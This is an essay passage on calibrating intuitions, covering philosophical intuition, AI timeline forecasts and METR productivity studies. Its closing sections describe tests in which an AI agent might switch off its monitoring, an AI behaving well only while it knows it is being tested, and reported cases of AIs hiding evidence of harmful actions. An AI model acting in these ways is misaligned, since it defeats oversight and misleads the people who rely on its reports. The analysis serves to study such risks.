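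This reply is good only if the unchecked cases resemble the checked ones in the relevant way. One of Galileo's opponents argued that a telescope might work on earthly objects and still distort heavenly ones. He was wrong, but the question was reasonable, and testing the telescope on more towers would not have answered it. Knowing how lenses work would help, because it gives a reason to expect them to affect light from a tower and light from the moon in the same way. Similarly, the financial analyst's good record at judging companies doesn't carry over to predicting their share prices. Predicting prices is much harder because other investors have already acted on the information used to judge the companies.

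Talbot (2009), in *Psychology and the Use of Intuitions in Philosophy*, argues that philosophical intuitions are in a worse position than eyesight. People know roughly when their eyes mislead them, such as when they are exhausted or looking at something far away. Philosophical intuitions go wrong across many topics, and no one has a general account of when to expect the errors. Talbot wants psychologists to find out how intuitions arise, including everyday ones about how to classify animals or household objects. If the same mental process produced both kinds of judgment, accuracy in the everyday ones would be some evidence that the philosophical ones are accurate too.

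In *Intuition & Calibration*, Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues (2012) thought that philosophers had no good way to calibrate their intuitions yet but might find one. Irikefe thinks they can already do it by extending results from cases that have been checked. The more cautious view seems right for a case like Bob's, because everyday uses of "know" mostly concern people whose evidence is connected to the facts in the normal way. The thought experiment breaks that connection, so a track record from everyday cases might not apply.

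### Can a person question everything at once?

Several commenters on Sotala's essay raised a different objection. Anyone who tests an intuition relies on her senses, memory and some rules of logic, and if pressed on why she trusts these, she eventually has to say that they just seem right. One commenter listed some beliefs of this kind, including that the universe exists, that effects have causes, and that the commenter isn't replaced every night by a new person with implanted memories. The commenter also mentioned the philosopher Michael Huemer, who argues that if something seems true to a person, she has at least some reason to believe it until she finds grounds for doubt.

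George Bealer pressed a similar point against critics of intuition. In Talbot's summary, Bealer says that their doubts also rest on intuitions. The doubts therefore have no support if intuitions are unreliable, and if intuitions are reliable, people should accept the many intuitions that treat intuitions as evidence. Talbot answers that intuitions could be reliable in general and still be wrong about whether intuitions are evidence, just as someone with good eyesight may be color-blind. The philosopher Lawrence BonJour argues that without intuition people would have no justification for their basic methods of reasoning. Talbot replies that even if this is true, it only supports intuitions about reasoning, because a mind that is excellent at logic could still be hopeless at ethics.

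The objection does show that Sotala's advice to "always question the workings of our minds" can't mean questioning everything at once. But people can test a few intuitions at a time while relying on others. Someone who measures the two lines in the optical illusion corrects her eyesight by using her eyes to read a ruler. This isn't circular, because reading a mark on a ruler doesn't depend on the impression that one line is longer. Similarly, in the Monty Hall problem, a person can use her trust in counting to overturn her feeling that the odds are even.

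This method can fail when all the available intuitions share a mistake. Two thermometers from the same faulty batch will agree and both be wrong. The philosopher Brian Weatherson similarly argued that people can check sight against touch and hearing, but that it is hard to see how to divide intuitions into separate kinds that could check one another. Irikefe replies that the senses also need checking, so comparing them doesn't meet Cummins's standard either. That is true, but agreement between sight and touch is still better evidence than agreement between two glances, because the two senses are less likely to be wrong together.

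Comparing different people's intuitions is only limited help in deciding whether to trust them. Muehlhauser's *Intuitions Aren't Shared That Way* (2012) reported that 26% of Westerners but 56% of East Asians said Bob knows that Jill drives an American car. If that were right, philosophers could not assume that everyone shares their intuitions. But the original survey had only 23 East Asian participants, and when Kim and Yuan repeated it in 2015 with a larger group, they found no such difference. The agreement is some reassurance that philosophers aren't unusual, but it doesn't show that the shared answer is correct, since people all over the world also see the two equal lines as different lengths.

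There may be nothing more secure against which to check our most basic beliefs, such as that effects have causes. One commenter wrote that nobody knows whether they work and that they are "just unavoidable". That is a reason to keep using them, but it doesn't justify trusting the intuitions Sotala was worried about. A person can give up her estimate of how many people die in tornadoes and still trust logic and her eyes, which she needs to look up the right number.

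## How far should intuitive judgments about AI be trusted?

Two years after his essay, Sotala and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined whether people can judge when AI will match human thinking, a question on which intuition has very little to go on. They concluded that people, including experts, are bad at judging this. Part of their evidence turned out to be mistaken, but other researchers have since compared several kinds of judgments about AI with what happened.

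### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, started from Shanteau's list of task features that help or hinder experts. Predicting the arrival of human-level AI has few of the helpful features. Nobody had built such a machine, and someone who predicted a date thirty years away would have to wait that long for feedback. The only clear advantage is that people expect some of these predictions to be wrong.

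Armstrong and Sotala looked at 95 published predictions, most of which named a year or a range of years. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. The resulting dates were often fifty years apart. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, with 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

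That comparison was wrong. As Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, the public spreadsheet doesn't record who was an expert. It records how each person arrived at a prediction, and one possible entry is "expert authority". Sixty-two predictions have that label and 33 don't, the same numbers the paper gives for "experts" and "non-experts". The label seems to cover experts who gave no reason beyond their own judgment, along with non-experts who relied on what experts thought. Experts who argued from a model were counted as non-experts. At least five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups.

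Sotala's essay opens with this kind of mistake, in which correct arithmetic answers the wrong question.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. "AGI researchers" here are people trying to build AI with general, human-level abilities:

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
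| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a good deal, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The differences don't show which group was right. AGI researchers may have expected early success because they knew more, or they may have chosen the field because they already expected it.

In a blog post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala blamed the error on a misunderstanding over how he had coded the data. He was embarrassed but proud that he and Armstrong had published the spreadsheet that let Grace find the error. He argued that their overall conclusion survived because experts' dates disagree widely, many past predictions failed, and psychology suggests that it is hard to become good at making such predictions.

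The disagreement is the best of these reasons. If two experts give dates fifty years apart, at least one is badly wrong, and an outsider has no easy way to tell which. The failed predictions are weaker evidence than they look, because by 2012 only people who had named early dates could have failed. The psychology gives a reason to expect poor forecasts, but doesn't measure how poor they are. So it still seems right to put little trust in any one person's date. The claim that experts know no more than other people no longer has support, though nobody has shown that it is false.

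In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) repeated the faulty comparison two years before Grace caught it, but their case studies don't depend on it. They judged that the scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, had every sign of reliability and were still very wrong about how fast progress would be. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outside critic of the field, was much closer to the truth.

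Armstrong and Sotala had also argued that people predict steady work fairly well but insights badly. Their example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They thought any forecast of when it would be proved would need very wide margins. The arrival of human-level AI could be even harder to predict, because nobody knew which insights it would require, if any, whereas mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove.

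### Forecasts that came due

Shorter forecasts give better evidence because someone can score them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on the topics involved and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. By the time the organizers wrote *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they could score 38 of the 172 questions. Four were about AI performance, and these are the chances that each group had given to what happened:

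| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results aren't independent, because faster progress in AI makes all of them more likely, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four. If they were independent, the experts' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' figures about 1 in 32,000.

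The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't simply suspicious of all new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the scored questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

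Other forecasters expected too much of AI. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might advance over the next few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, scored their group's predictions and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, a figure they later raised to 75%. For example, they had expected the best score on a coding test to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%.

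Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public had expected AI progress to be much slower than it was, and AI experts had expected it to be somewhat slower. The leaders of AI companies had expected it to be a little faster than it was. Todd included himself among those who had underestimated it.

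These errors are hard to correct with a single adjustment because different groups err in opposite directions. Someone who has learned that "people underestimate AI" will make a company leader's forecast worse by moving the date earlier, and someone who has learned that "people hype AI" will make a superforecaster's forecast worse by moving it later.

### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge what AI is doing for them now. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the programmer could use AI on each task.

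| Whose estimate | Effect of AI on the time tasks took |
|---|---|
| Economists | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| The programmers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The programmers, afterward | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the programmers afterward thought it had taken about 80. The uncertainty range for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been close to zero. Even a 2% slowdown would be far from the 20% speedup the programmers perceived, so METR (2025) considered the evidence for the gap between perceived and actual time stronger than the evidence for the slowdown.

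The slowdown result is now out of date, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and AI has improved a great deal since then. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI now seemed to save the returning programmers 18% of their time, with a range from 38% saved to 9% lost. It seemed to save the new programmers 4%, with a range from 15% saved to 9% lost.

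They considered these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for three of them and does nothing for the rest. AI then saves her 3 hours out of 20, or 15%. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the trial will find no saving. Lower pay probably put some people off too. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took.

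METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed and value can differ because someone who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour may have saved days on something she didn't need. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favored the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and had adjusted their answers toward the truth. If so, learning about a bias helped them more than it helped the students whom Lichtenstein and colleagues warned about bias in judgments about causes of death, but nobody has measured how productive the staff were.

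A better check is to give everyone the same task, so that nobody can hold back an awkward one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people one of two AI models and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program run faster. With the newer model, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older one, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this pilot compared two AI models, so it can't show how much faster people are with AI than without it.

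The choice of what to measure also matters. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* cites a study which found that programmers can write much more code with AI but don't release correspondingly more new software. A programmer may correctly sense that she is writing far more code and still misjudge how much more she is finishing.

### How soon now?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

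Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI's help explained about 80% of the acceleration. Earlier forecasters rarely had evidence from inside a leading company, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

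The group's record is also mixed. Its 2025 predictions were too fast, but its August 2026 forecasts were too slow. Even the boldest of those forecasts put the chance of the speed-up that the group now infers from METR's report below 4%. The group acknowledges this, and its explanation for the miss is still preliminary.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought AI with general, human-level abilities was very unlikely to arrive early. One question, which the Forecasting Research Institute expects to score in 2030, was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would have affirmed by then that such AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. They answered four years before METR's report, so some may have changed their minds since.

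More recently, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research, which could lead to better AI that speeds it up further.

Past performance doesn't clearly favor either view. Experts and superforecasters underestimated AI on the tournament questions already scored, so their odds for 2030 may also be too low. But the AI Futures Project has been wrong in both directions within two years, and its new dates depend heavily on one report whose best evidence outsiders can't see. One advantage of its forecast is that everyone will know by the end of 2027 whether it was right.

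### When a claim sounds absurd

Many people reject the early dates because they sound like science fiction. LessWrong writers use the term "absurdity heuristic" for rejecting a claim because it sounds strange. This is often a good shortcut, since most people who claim to have built a perpetual motion machine are wrong and nobody has time to inspect every machine. But a claim can also sound strange just because nothing like it has happened before, as with most new technology. An AI with a gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad may have sounded strange in 2022. The tournament doesn't show whether that is why people gave it such low odds, since they may have expected the slower progress of earlier years to continue.

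Noticing that you doubted a claim because it sounded absurd doesn't make the claim true. Suppose that someone gives a claim a 5% chance based on the evidence, and then feels that it is absurd. If it would sound equally absurd whether it was true or false, the feeling has a Bayes factor of 1, and she should stay at 5%. It would be just as wrong to jump to 50% when a friend points out that she was only reacting to how strange the claim sounded as to drop to zero because of the feeling, since the friend hasn't given her any evidence for the claim.

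People who make strange predictions like to cite earlier ones that came true after critics laughed at them. Such a list is a biased sample, like the deaths reported in a newspaper, because few people remember the ridiculed predictions that failed. Fears need the same care, since the danger from AI may be real even if someone's fear of it comes from a film.

### Two intuitions compared

A programmer's feeling that AI speeds her up is much easier to test than a feeling about whether AI will escape human control. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, reliable cues and practice with feedback, suggest what to ask about each:

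| | "This tool makes me faster" | "AI will escape human control" | "AI will stay under human control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What experience produced it? | Many hours of using the tool | Stories, arguments and news of AI misbehaving | Years of using software that people could switch off |
| Does that experience resemble the case? | Yes, except that she never sees how long the same task takes without AI | Only partly, since fictional machines and today's AI may both differ from future AI | Only partly, since ordinary software doesn't make plans or work alone for hours |
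| What feedback was there? | Finished tasks, but nothing to compare them with | Some on small failures, none on the final outcome | Some on small failures, none on the final outcome |
| What would count as a check? | Timing tasks after a coin flip decides which ones get AI | Tests that give AI a chance to evade its overseers | The same tests |

The programmer can run her own check by listing her tasks for the next month, flipping a coin to decide whether to use AI for each one, and recording how long each one takes. The list needs to include the tasks she would hate to do by hand.

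Nobody can do this for the question of control, and people learn very little by waiting to see what happens. Suppose an alarmed person thinks there is a 2% chance of AI escaping control in the next year, while a reassured person thinks there is none. If the year passes safely, the Bayes factor in favor of the reassured view is 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02. Five safe years would raise it only to about 1.11, so the lack of a disaster so far is a poor reason to feel safe. But the alarmed person still has to give the reassured view slightly more credence after each safe year, because if she just moves the date back every time, nothing could ever show that she was wrong.

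We can learn more from tests. Suppose researchers give an AI agent a chance to switch off its own monitoring. The alarmed person predicted a 60% probability that it would do so, and the reassured person predicted 20%. If the agent switches the monitoring off, the result favors alarm by a factor of 3 (0.6 ÷ 0.2). If it leaves the monitoring on, the result favors reassurance by a factor of 2 (0.8 ÷ 0.4). Both people have to write down their predictions beforehand, or each will be tempted to say afterward that they expected the result.

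Such tests have the same weakness as testing Galileo's telescope on towers. A more capable AI might recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts, so a good result today is limited reassurance about later systems. A bad result is also limited evidence of danger, because an agent that switches off its monitoring in a laboratory may be easy to stop elsewhere. Ordinary work provides some feedback too. METR's survey collected cases in which AIs had taken harmful actions and tried to hide the evidence, but catching a small deception doesn't show whether people would catch a large one.

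People also can't settle the question by siding with whoever forecasts best. The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the most accurate people in its tournament were more or less worried about long-term dangers, including AI, and found almost no connection. Someone who predicted the olympiad medal may deserve more trust about next year's test scores, but so far that record is little reason to adopt her level of worry about long-term dangers.
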